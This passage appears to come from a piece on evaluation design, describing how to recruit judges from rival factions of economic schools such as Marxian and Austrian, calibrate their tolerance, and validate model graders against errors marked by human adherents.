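Factions within schools are the harder problem. A Marxian who follows Kliman's temporal reading may reject an answer that accepts Okishio's theorem, while another Marxian would reject one that omits it. Some Austrians explain interest by time preference alone, and others also cite the productivity of longer production methods. If all six judges came from one faction, a model could do well by learning only that faction's views.

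Testers should recruit judges from several factions of a school and ask whether each answer states a position that informed members of the school hold, even if the judge does not. They can also measure how tolerant the judges are. Suppose followers of the temporal reading of Marx accept 90% of answers written by economists in their own camp, 65% of those by other Marxians, and 63% of the model's. The model is then doing almost as well as a Marxian from a rival camp, though it would seem to be failing if measured against a target of 100%.

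Adherents may approve of an answer because it flatters their school, or reject one because it mentions a real weakness. Their judgements are easier to check if they are asked to identify a specific error and name a text that contradicts it. A historian of economic thought from outside the school could then review the disputed cases.

Model graders can still help with larger tests. Once adherents have marked the errors in 150 answers, researchers can measure how many of those errors a model grader catches and how often it marks a correct statement as an error. A grader that catches 28 of 30 errors about Marx but only 10 of 30 about Veblen could score thousands of answers on Marxian economics, but institutionalists would still have to grade the answers on their own school.
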